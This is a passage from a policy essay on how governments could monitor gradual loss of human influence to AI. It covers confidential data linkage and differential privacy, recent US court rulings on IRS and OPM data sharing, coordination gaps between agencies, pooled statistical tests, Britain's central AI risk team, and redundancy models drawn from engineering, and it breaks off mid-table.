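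Adding takes little computing, but matching records or fitting a statistical model takes far more and requires many more messages between the machines. The bigger drawback for a monitor is that analysts can't look at the records. Analysts who could read the semiconductor files might notice that one list contained a thousand small workshops missing from the other, but if they saw only the encrypted result, they would have no reason to doubt the productivity figure. Lawyers would also have to settle whether sending an encrypted part of a tax record counts as disclosing it.

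Adding noise protects published results. Without it, any two of the three ministries could combine their figures and subtract them from the published total to find the third's. The Census Bureau addresses this problem by making small random changes to the statistics it publishes, under a framework called differential privacy. The changes must be large enough to protect people but small enough to keep the statistics useful.

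The size of the noise depends on a number called ε, which limits how much any one record can affect the chance of a given result. A lower ε means more privacy. A common method for releasing a count adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε at 1, this is about 1.4 people, which hardly matters. But every statistic about the same people uses up part of the total ε. If 20 counts split a total of 1 equally, each gets 0.05 and the standard deviation rises to about 28. The noise in the change from one year's count to the next then has a standard deviation of about 40, because both counts are noisy.

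Differential privacy suits national trends better than small occupations or towns, where a loss of influence might first appear. In a group of 2 million people, a 1% annual decline is 20,000 people, so added noise of 40 people would be negligible. In a group of 2,000, the same decline is 20 people, and the noise would hide it.

Business data is harder still to protect with noise, because the noise has to conceal the largest contribution that any one business could make. In a total of AI companies' revenue, noise large enough to hide the biggest company might also hide the trend. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed AI share of GDP could face this problem, since a few companies would account for much of it. It would probably make more sense to require those companies to publish some figures by name.

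The United States is testing several of these methods through the National Secure Data Service, the demonstration project for linking agencies' data. NCSES's *Demonstration Projects* reports nearly 40 trials, including some on linkage and privacy-preserving technology. The National Secure Data Service's overview, *Your Front Door to America's Data* (July 2026), lists a secure computing environment for approved users as "coming soon". An American observatory that opened in early 2027 could not count on the service being finished.

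### The dispute over information silos

The legal barriers that hinder statisticians also limit what a government can do to the people in its files. Someone who can join tax, employment and benefit records can find a person, learn where their money comes from and threaten to cut it off. This is a serious objection to pooling for a project concerned with people's influence over the state, and recent events in the United States have made it much less hypothetical.

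On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (White House, 2025). The order required agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records for finding waste, fraud and abuse, and to let agencies consolidate those records. Agency heads also had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that hindered this sharing. The order covered data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by private companies.

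There is a reasonable case for pooling some data, since an agency that cannot check another's records may pay the same claim twice or keep paying someone who has died. But the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued that the order contradicted good data security practice and served deportation at the expense of privacy. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so its effect depended largely on whether officials respected the confidentiality statutes.

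In one important case, legal barriers did not stop agencies from sharing confidential data. Under an agreement between the agencies, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began in July 2025 to process requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required the immigration agency to supply an address for each taxpayer first. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reported that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, whether or not it was a real postcode. The IRS had released 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy.

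A federal appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. One judge wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* describes the order as a preliminary injunction. Such an order rests on a finding that the arrangement was likely unlawful, so the case could continue. The restrictions date from after Watergate, when Congress learned how the Nixon administration had abused taxpayers' information. They are in the same section of the tax code that keeps the Bureau of Labor Statistics from correcting its list of employers.

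In another case, Judge Denise Cote ruled in October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the law by disclosing millions of federal employee records to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. The dispute began before the executive order but concerned the same issue. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reported that the government had given no credible explanation of why the team needed personal information to modernise the office. The court has not yet decided on a remedy, according to Trujillo (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' side in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want any remaining copies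 deleted.

Supporters of sharing data for statistics can fairly reply that neither case involved statistics. The immigration agency wanted the addresses of particular people so that it could act against them, a use that every American gateway for statistics forbids. The American Economic Association's proposal would also exclude data on individual employees. Neither case is evidence that giving statisticians the number of workers at a semiconductor plant would endanger anyone.

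I would not take too much comfort from that distinction, though, and a legislature shouldn't either.

The courts acted only after the IRS had released tens of thousands of addresses, and a ruling cannot undo what officials have already learned. A linked file built for research is also more tempting to misuse than the separate files it came from. A file recording who relies on AI for political or personal decisions would be valuable to any government or company that wanted to influence those people.

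Misuse of confidential data can also make statistics less accurate. The tax system depends on millions of people voluntarily reporting their income. The National Academies workshop report explains that the IRS believes they do so partly because they expect confidentiality. If people stopped trusting that promise, the figures would get worse for the monitor and everyone else who uses them.

### What a founding law could grant

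A new observatory would start with no access to any of these records. Even an established body can lose access through an unrelated reform. The Education Department used to collect income information from student loan borrowers and shared data with the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of legislation. After a change in the law, the department began getting the information from the IRS, which made it confidential tax data, and the budget office lost access. Fox Rothschild's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill with a section on restoring that access.

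The advantage of a new body is that its founding law can grant many gateways at once. Ten agencies sharing data with one another would need agreements between 45 pairs, while an observatory would need only ten gateways, one from each agency. The observatory would also be able to tell an agency's lawyers clearly what the data were for.

As CIPSEA shows, a general permission to share data would leave Title 13 and section 6103 in force, so such an Act would have to amend both explicitly. That would make it harder to pass. Congress has not managed to open limited business tax data to two agencies with decades of experience protecting confidential records, and it would probably be warier of a new body with a less familiar purpose.

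The advantage does not require a new body either. The same Act could give the gateways to an existing statistical agency, and in Britain the ONS already has most of them. The agency could link the records and run the analysis, while the observatory chose the questions and interpreted the results without holding any identifiable files. This would answer much of the objection about power, because a government that wanted to misuse the observatory would find only statistics there. However, the observatory would have to wait until the agency's staff and computers were available, so the Act should fund the linking as well as permit it.

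Whoever links the records will have to decide how long to keep the linked files. Deleting them after each report would stop a later government from using them for another purpose. But a monitor of slow change will sometimes need to recalculate old figures under a new definition, which requires the old records. As a reasonable compromise, each source agency could keep an unaltered copy of the records it supplied, under its existing confidentiality law, so that statisticians could link them again if they had a good reason.

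## Coordination gaps when the task is spread across agencies

A legal gateway lets agencies pool their data but does not make anyone responsible for studying it. Under dispersed monitoring, each agency's remit, budget and minister direct its staff towards its own field. This is good enough for many changes. A labour ministry will notice a collapse in junior vacancies even without coordination, and its economists will probably understand the figures better than a central team would. Dispersed monitoring works less well for changes that span several fields.

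### How agencies miss things between them

The simplest coordination gap is a matter that no agency is responsible for. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes several that once existed in American financial regulation. Five federal agencies each supervised part of the industry, and critics complained that some nonbank institutions had no supervisor. The influence of AI companions on their users' political opinions could fall into a similar gap, because an electoral commission looks at campaign spending, a media regulator at broadcasters and a health agency at illness. Officials can find such gaps by listing what needs monitoring and noting which agency, if any, is responsible for each item.

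The list would not show where several agencies could monitor something but each leaves it to another. For example, a labour inspectorate, an equality body and a data protection authority could all ask how often recruiters overrule the software that ranks applicants. Each has too few staff and good reason to expect another to ask. Freeman and Rossi note that agencies may neglect a shared duty more readily because they can blame each other when something goes wrong.

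Agreements to avoid duplication can make coordination gaps worse. In 1954 the US drug and trade regulators agreed that normally only one of them would take action against a company over its advertising of prescription drugs. That is fair to the company, but if two monitors made such an agreement and the one with the job neglected it, the other would have a written reason not to act.

Sometimes every agency does its job, but a pattern across their areas is visible only when someone combines their figures. A review of the agencies' remits would not find this gap, because each remit may be sound. More agreements between agencies may not close it either. Freeman and Rossi cite a count of 15 federal agencies and 71 interagency agreements in American food safety, where government auditors still found ineffective coordination in 2008.

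Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with a lack of coordination. Agencies can work closely together or never speak, whether or not their remits overlap. Removing the overlap would not make them talk, and it would remove the chance that one catches what another misses.

### Adding up four weak signals

Suppose a statistics office tracks the wage share, an audit office tracks how often officials overrule AI advice, a media regulator tracks how much of people's news AI selects, and a courts inspectorate tracks how often judges depart from AI-drafted rulings. The agencies agree in advance which direction of change in each figure counts as a loss of human influence. In the same year, each figure moves 1.2 standard deviations in that direction, where the standard deviation measures how much the figure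 usually moves by chance.

This shift has a z-score of 1.2. If nothing had really changed, an agency would see a shift at least this large about 11.5% of the time (a one-sided p of about 0.115). Analysts commonly require p to be below 0.05, so each of the four agencies correctly reports no significant change in its own figure.

Stouffer's method combines the four results by adding their z-scores and dividing by the standard deviation that the sum would have by chance. For four independent scores, that standard deviation is √4, or 2, so the combined z is 4.8/2 = 2.4. A result that high would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time.

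But the agencies' signals may not be independent. A recession could move several of them at once, and so could a flaw in a survey that two agencies share. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is 4 + 12ρ and the combined z is 4.8/√(4 + 12ρ).

| Correlation between signals | Combined z | One-sided p | Limit on z if more agencies saw the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.008 | None |
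| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.04 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 1.70 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agencies would be only slightly more convincing than four. The analyst would also rarely know the correlation. With ten yearly readings from two agencies, an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true value could easily be 0 or 0.5. The analyst would probably learn more from finding out how each agency collects its data than from the estimate.

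If the agencies instead kept working separately and each lowered its alarm threshold to z = 1.2, at least one would raise an alarm in 39% of the years when nothing had changed, assuming their signals were independent.

A fairer comparison gives both approaches the same rate of false alarms, say one in every twenty quiet years. Suppose a real loss of influence moves each agency's figure by 1.2 standard deviations on average. If the signals are independent, at least one of the four agencies would notice the loss on its own about 48% of the time, while the pooled test would detect it about 77% of the time.

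Pooling is also easy to abuse. An analyst who saw the figures before deciding which direction meant a loss of influence could make every score positive. Four indicators that had moved purely at random would then give a combined z of about 1.6 on average. Even with the directions fixed in advance, a combined z of 2.4 is only evidence that at least one of the four figures has really changed. It does not show that one change caused another, so it cannot confirm the kind of feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

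The method needs no confidential records, which is a large practical advantage. Each agency sends a single number, so the restrictions on tax and census files hardly matter. But the agencies would have to change what they publish. Even when they find "no significant change", they would have to report the size of the shift, because the analyst needs that number.

### The 9/11 Commission and its critics

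A well-known case of unshared information is the US government's failure to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. The national commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that the CIA had learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa. Two months later the agency learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the terrorist watchlist until late August 2001, and both took part in the hijackings.

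Other information failed to circulate even within the FBI. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. A month later, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had alarmed his instructors. Nobody connected the two reports before the attacks. A dedicated observatory could have the same problem if its economists and media researchers did not read each other's work.

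The law was an obstacle partly because officials misunderstood it. In August 2001, FBI staff kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Mihdhar because they thought the rules on using intelligence required it. The Commission concluded they had misread the rules. Any new gateway for statistical data should come with plain guidance on what it permits, since cautious staff will otherwise assume it permits very little.

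More generally, the Commission found that nobody had been firmly in charge of the case and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in government and assign tasks across agencies. It recommended a national counterterrorism centre and a single director of intelligence, and Congress provided for both in 2004.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, objected that the Commission's account of events did not support its plan for reorganisation. The warnings that mattered arrived among many others that led nowhere, and they are easy to pick out now because we know what happened. Even the Phoenix agent did not predict suicide pilots and was more worried about a bomb on an aircraft. The Commission itself accepted that no one could know whether any particular step would have defeated the plot.

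Posner also feared that centralising intelligence would reduce the variety of views within it. Freeman and Rossi cite him for the distinction between coordinating intelligence agencies and centralising them. Creating a central body moved the boundary between agencies but did not remove it. Freeman and Rossi note that the new director gained a large amount of authority over budgets and staff but still had to coordinate with the Defense Department's intelligence units.

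The objection about hindsight is weaker for a monitor of slow trends, because new figures arrive every year and can show whether a suspicious pattern continues. If the four agencies in the example had signals with a correlation of 0.3 and saw the same shifts again the next year, with errors independent of the first year's, the combined z would rise from 1.74 to 2.46. Waiting for the second set of figures would take a year, which could matter if people were meanwhile losing the skills they would need to take decisions back from AI systems.

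Posner's objection to reorganisation still applies. The failures over Mihdhar and Moussaoui are good evidence that someone should have had the duty to combine information and the authority to get answers, but much weaker evidence that everyone collecting it should have worked for the same body.

### Britain's central function for AI risk

Britain tried to coordinate its regulators without creating a new one. In a white paper of March 2023, the science department asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and accountability, within their own fields. It also proposed a central function inside government to monitor AI risks across the economy. The plan was for dispersed monitoring with a lead agency, although the white paper was mainly about regulating AI, and measuring human influence was not one of its aims.

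Critics doubted the design from the start. According to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024), the Royal Statistical Society thought that dividing responsibility between existing regulators "does not meet the scale of the challenge" and called for central leadership. In autumn 2023, the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* questioned whether the planned activities would create a unit with enough skill and authority to coordinate the regulators.

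In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, pointed out that large parts of the economy had no regulator or were only partly regulated, so it was unclear who would apply the principles there. Its examples included recruitment, for which no regulator had full responsibility, and the work of central government departments, such as administering benefits. In these areas, people could lose influence over decisions that matter a great deal to them.

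The government answered its critics in February 2024. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published by the science department, accepted that regulators could not succeed "by acting in isolation" and made several promises:

- A new team of specialists in risk, regulation and AI would monitor risks that cut across sectors.
- A register of AI risks for the whole economy would serve as "a single source of truth" and help to identify risks that fell between regulators.
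- The government would review gaps in regulators' powers and remits.
- A steering committee of officials and regulators would begin work by spring 2024.

The UK government offered regulators £10 million to build their skills and asked fourteen bodies, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

Some of this already existed, as the department had set up its Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 and introduced the register that year. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a minister told Parliament that the team assessed risks, monitored those on the register and identified which part of government owned each one. Naming an owner is a sensible remedy when several agencies each leave a risk to the others.

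Making a department responsible for a risk achieves little, however, if it has no deadline. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister was asked whether the department had to act by a set date once a risk was on the register. The minister replied that the right plan depended on the risk and that in many cases another department was in the lead. The central team could say who ought to act but had no evident way to make them do it.

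The public had no easy way to check either. In early 2024 the department told Parliament that it would start publishing the register that spring (Parallel Parliament). After the general election that July, a member of the House of Lords asked whether and when the new government would introduce the register. In December 2024 the government confirmed that the register existed but gave no date for publishing it, saying it was "considering how best to engage the wider public" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). An unpublished register may help officials, but outsiders cannot point out what is missing from it.

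Progress on the gaps between regulators is also hard to see. *Governance of AI*, a parliamentary committee's report from shortly before the election, welcomed the promised review of regulators' powers and urged the next government to finish it. In October 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights held a hearing with three witnesses, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The committee heard that the government had still announced no plans to deal with the broad range of current AI risks or with significant gaps in regulators' capability and resources (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, UK Parliament transcript, 2025).

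The register itself survived the change of government. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in February 2026 that the register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of their own AI risks and share it with the central team. That may be enough for departments that want help, but those that most need watching would be the least likely to share their logs.

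The department that housed the team existed until 2026, when two other departments and the Cabinet Office took over its responsibilities, according to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reports that AI policy went to the Cabinet Office.

In July 2026 the prime minister created an AI Taskforce there to direct the government's AI strategy and lead on spreading AI through the public sector. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the centre of government, but it did not mention the Central AI Risk Function. If the team now works alongside the taskforce, other departments may be more likely to reply to it, but it would also share an office with the people whose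 job is to get those departments to use more AI.

Two parliamentary committees reviewed the results in late 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms, but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The committee wanted a new law and a new regulator. Its chair said a single AI regulator should set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules, as quoted in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government had two months to respond, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

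In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal power to examine AI models. A central team that can neither require incident reports nor examine models will mostly learn what others choose to tell it.

The British team had no published legal duty, its host department lasted only about three years, and a change of government interrupted its plans, so its experience doesn't show that a lead agency cannot work. It is better evidence that a central function needs a legal basis and a published product than that Britain should have built a dedicated observatory.

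Even a well-run register would have missed patterns that appear only when the agencies' figures are combined. A register lists things that might go wrong, with a rating for each, and the four agencies in the example had nothing to enter because none of them had found a risk. To detect what they had in common, the central team would have needed their figures every year, including the ones that looked unimportant.

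### Which coordination tools would suit monitoring

Governments will have to coordinate agencies under almost any arrangement, because legislatures keep dividing work between them. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites a finding that the average American law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. It also reports that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies is rarely politically feasible and may only turn a dispute between two agencies into a dispute within one. They examine tools that agencies can use instead, but their examples come from regulation, where agencies make binding decisions, so some of the tools fit monitoring better than others.

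**Consultation duties** range from very weak to very strong. At the weak end, a law provides that one agency "may consult" another, which adds little because agencies can usually do so anyway. A stronger version requires a public reply. For example, before the US Environmental Protection Agency issues certain pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views. If they comment within 30 days, it must publish the comments with its response.

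This would adapt well to monitoring. A central body could send each agency any finding that touched its field and publish the agency's answer, or note that it had not answered. If an industry's wage share had fallen only because industry codes had been corrected, the agency could say so before the finding misled anyone. If three agencies each replied that recruitment software was another's responsibility, everyone could see the gap. The duty would take some staff time. Freeman and Rossi stress that agencies need money for it and that consultation often comes too late to change anything. Agencies should therefore have a say when the central body designs an indicator, as well as when it reports a result.

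A law can go further by making another agency's advice the default. The US energy regulator must follow the recommendations of other federal agencies when it licenses hydropower dams, unless it publishes findings that the recommendations conflict with the law. A monitoring law could similarly require agencies to use common definitions, such as that of an AI-made decision, unless they could show that doing so conflicted with their legal duties.

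The strongest form of coordination, which requires another agency's consent, would be a mistake for monitoring because a ministry could then block a finding that its own officials had stopped checking the AI's work.

**Joint rules** are regulations that two or more agencies issue together. They made up only 139 of 3,572 American federal rules in 2010, or 3.9%. Agencies can change them only by going through another public process, unless the legislature intervenes. This would protect a long series of measurements from an agency that wanted to change a definition to avoid a bad figure, but a list of AI products in a joint rule would soon be out of date. It would make more sense to put the definition of a human decision in the rule and keep the list of technologies somewhere easier to revise.

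Agencies can also agree on a measure without making a rule. In 2008 American agencies used different figures for the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. The transportation department used $7, the energy department a range from $0 to $20, and the environmental agency preliminary estimates of $40 and $68. The figures differed partly because some agencies counted only damage within the United States while others counted it worldwide. A working group led from the White House settled on a shared range in 2010, with a central estimate of $21. Agencies measuring human influence would have similar disagreements, for example over whether a decision counts as human if an official approves it without reading it.

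**Written agreements**, usually called memoranda of understanding, are the most common tool for coordinating agencies, and they are quick to write and easy to change. In 2005, the US energy and futures regulators used one to set out how the energy regulator could request trading data and who could see it. For monitoring, such agreements would suit practical details such as which figures an agency sends, in what form and by what date.

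Agreements between agencies are a poor foundation for the monitoring itself, because courts generally cannot enforce them and an agency that loses interest can stop cooperating. Many are also unpublished. Freeman and Rossi suggest expiry dates and measures of progress, so that agencies have to revisit the agreements. A compulsory review date would be safer here than an expiry date, which could let a yearly series lapse because nobody renewed the agreement.

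Naming a lead agency makes it clear whom to ask, but achieves little else by itself. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in approving power lines on federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies kept applying to one agency after another. A new agreement in 2009 set deadlines, created a single shared record and made the departments that managed federal land the lead agencies there. Britain's central AI team was in much the same position as the Department of Energy in 2006, because it had to coordinate work that other bodies controlled.

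Freeman and Rossi want presidents to take a larger part in coordination, because agencies in serious conflict need someone above them to settle it. This is reasonable for power lines but a problem when agencies are measuring citizens' influence over the government. A president or prime minister who controlled the coordination could decide which agencies' figures to combine.

Putting the duties in a statute would reduce that risk. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that coordination laws can blur who is accountable and insulate agencies from the president, which she considers a danger to the president's role as head of the administration. Some of that insulation would be useful for a monitor if the law also made clear who was accountable for the combined findings.

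The tools only help agencies deal with a matter that at least one of them has already noticed, and no agency would start a consultation over a shift of 1.2 standard deviations. Someone therefore has to combine the figures routinely, before there is anything to discuss. A law could require each agency to send its yearly figures and their margins of error to a named body, which would have to publish the combined result every year, even when it found nothing. That body could be a statistics office acting as lead agency, or a small hub. The calculation would take an afternoon, but working out whether the four signals were independent would require people who knew how each agency had produced its numbers.

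## Redundancy and overlap as a source of reliable detection

Combining weak signals helps when agencies watch different things, but agencies can also watch the same thing, so that one catches what another misses. Engineers call this redundancy and rely on it heavily, which is why an airliner has more engines than it needs to stay in the air. People in government more often call it duplication and try to remove it.

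### Landau's argument and Bendor's evidence

The political scientist Martin Landau applied the engineers' view to public administration in 1969. His article opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot could make up for a faulty rudder with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government needed similar redundancy. Officials often don't know which policy will work, so he wanted them to try several competing ones at once and keep them separate.

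Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". The warning applies directly to monitoring. Human influence has no external reference point, so a second monitor's results may be the best available check on the first's.

*Redundancy in Public Transit* (Bendor, 1980) tested the idea in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a bus agency and a separate rail district ran overlapping services. The buses stopped for two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. But problems at one operator hardly affected the other, and the two together were more reliable than either alone. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* describes how overlap helped again after the 1989 earthquake,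 when commuters switched from the Bay Bridge to other bridges or to the rail tube under the bay. The tube had a great deal of unused capacity, which a review might have considered wasteful a year earlier.

In Washington, D.C., a single operator ran both buses and trains. The system was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because its technical design was conservative, but managers neglected the old bus system. Britain's statistics office similarly neglected its labour force survey.

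Passengers soon notice a strike on one transport service and can take another, but a monitor that has stopped working reports no change, just as a working monitor does in a quiet year. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a similar problem with the Boeing 737's rudder controls. A reserve part could fail without anyone noticing, which left the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster". A second monitor is therefore of limited use unless someone tests whether it works.

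### Three agencies and two kinds of error

Suppose three agencies each measure how often officials overrule AI advice. If overruling declines, each has a 0.5 chance of noticing in a given year. If nothing has changed, each has a 0.1 chance of reporting a decline.

In this example, three agencies each have a 0.5 probability of missing a real decline in human influence and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm. If their errors are independent, at least one agency will notice a real decline with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, but the probability of at least one false alarm also rises, to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

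One remedy is to act only when at least two of the three agencies agree. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a majority rule of this kind in 1956, when engineers were trying to build reliable computers from unreliable vacuum tubes. With this rule, the chance of detection is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5, and the chance of a false alarm is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. A majority is no more likely than a single agency to detect a decline, but its alarms are much more trustworthy. The last column of the table assumes that a real decline occurs in one year out of ten.

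| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of detecting a real decline | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet year | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| Any one of three | 0.875 | 0.271 | 26% |
| Two of three | 0.5 | 0.028 | 66% |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.001 | 93% |

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 disaster. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. If several offices can each stop a launch, unsafe launches become rarer and needless delays more common. The effect of adding offices on reliability therefore depends on what each office has the power to do.

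A monitor of human influence can use one rule for when to investigate and another for when to warn the public. A missed decline could be hard to reverse, so one agency's alarm could trigger a closer look, such as a larger survey the next year. Because repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore the monitor, a public warning could wait until a second agency agreed.

The figure of 0.875 also makes overlap look better than it is, because it comes with far more false alarms. Suppose each agency's measurements are normally distributed, and thresholds are set so that every arrangement has a 0.1 chance of a false alarm. Acting whenever any one agency raises an alarm would then detect 65% of real declines, and acting only when at least two of the three do would detect 74%. A single body that pooled all three sets of measurements would detect 83%.

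It is therefore reasonable to assume that a dedicated observatory with about as much data as the three agencies together would detect a decline with probability 0.8. With only one agency's data, the probability would be 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the observatory makes no mistakes of its own. A poor definition of "overrule", for example, would affect all three sets of measurements.

Waiting is only a partial substitute for a second monitor. If one agency had a 0.5 chance of noticing a decline in human influence each year, and its misses were independent from year to year, it would have a 0.875 chance of noticing within three years. But an agency that missed the decline because it asked the wrong survey question would probably miss it again.

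### Misses with a shared cause

Engineers have often been wrong to assume that redundant parts would fail independently. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. Downer reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, any one of which could have kept the aircraft under control. In 1996 the guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it couldn't handle a number that was too large. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason at almost the same time.

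*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that spread from one part to another, as on the DC-10, from failures with a common outside cause, such as the ash. Both kinds of failure could happen to monitoring agencies. If one agency leaked companies' confidential answers, companies might stop answering the other agencies too. If several agencies used the same flawed survey, they would all be wrong even though none had affected the others.

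Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, write that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail. The size of this benefit is harder to work out, and Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, found that engineers had long had difficulty assessing it for safety systems.

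A simple method is the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that one agency misses a real decline, and let β be the fraction of its misses that come from a cause all the agencies share. All three then miss the decline either because of the shared cause or because each happens to miss it separately:

miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the probability that all three agencies miss the decline is 0.15 + 0.35³, or about 0.19. They would therefore detect it with probability 0.81, which is almost the same as the 0.8 assumed for the single body. If their misses were independent, the probability of detection would be 0.875.

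The formula is an approximation that assumes parts rarely fail, but an agency that misses half of all declines fails often. An exact calculation gives 0.79. The two arrangements are effectively tied, and small changes in the assumptions would put either one ahead.

The model is more useful for deciding where to spend money. With β at 0.3, the shared cause alone makes every agency miss 15% of declines, so no number of agencies could detect more than 85%. A second agency raises detection by more than 20 percentage points, a third by about 8 and a fourth by about 3. With three agencies, reducing β from 0.3 to 0.1 would improve detection about as much as adding seven more agencies. A government that already had two or three agencies would therefore do better to give one of them a different source of data than to set up another.

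Whoever combines the agencies' results can also become a shared cause of failure. Downer points out that a redundant system needs something to decide which part has failed, and engineers can't duplicate that component endlessly. In 1989, an airliner crashed at Kegworth in England after its crew shut down the healthy engine instead of the failing one. A hub that counted the agencies' votes could similarly dismiss the only agency that was right. Having every agency publish its own result would help, because outsiders could then count the votes themselves.

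### How extra monitors can make detection worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to add guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, and each has a counterpart in monitoring.

Sagan's first reason is that an added part can cause the others to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines, perhaps by starting a fire. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing during a flight, which is far higher than for any real airliner, the aircraft would crash 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind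 when it chose two engines for the 777.

An extra monitor could do similar damage by discrediting the others. If one agency announced a collapse in human influence and had to withdraw the claim, the public might not distinguish it from agencies that had been more careful. Each additional survey also takes up companies' time, and companies may answer all the surveys less carefully as a result.

Sagan's second reason is that guards may put in less effort if they expect others to do the work. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) raised a related objection to earlier studies of government, which had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agents to give a task. The agents, whose goals may differ from the leader's, then choose how much effort to put in.

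The three agencies in the example would have reason to leave the work to each other. The first to look for a decline adds 50 percentage points to the chance of detection, the second adds 25 and the third only 12.5. If looking costs each agency the same, the third might prefer to spend its money on a duty that no one else shares. If all three reason this way and each agency's chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.3, their combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. That is better than one diligent agency at 0.5 but worse than the single body at 0.8. To match the single body, each agency would need to stay above about 0.42, even if their errors were independent.

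Shared causes would reduce the figure further, to about 0.60 by an exact calculation with β at 0.3. The beta-factor formula gives 0.67, which is higher than the figure for independent agencies. Shared causes cannot raise the figure, so the formula is unsuitable for monitors this weak.

The estimated damage from shirking depends heavily on how one models it. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that each added guard more plausibly reduces the others' effectiveness by a constant percentage. The table shows how effective the whole force would be under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's.

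| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
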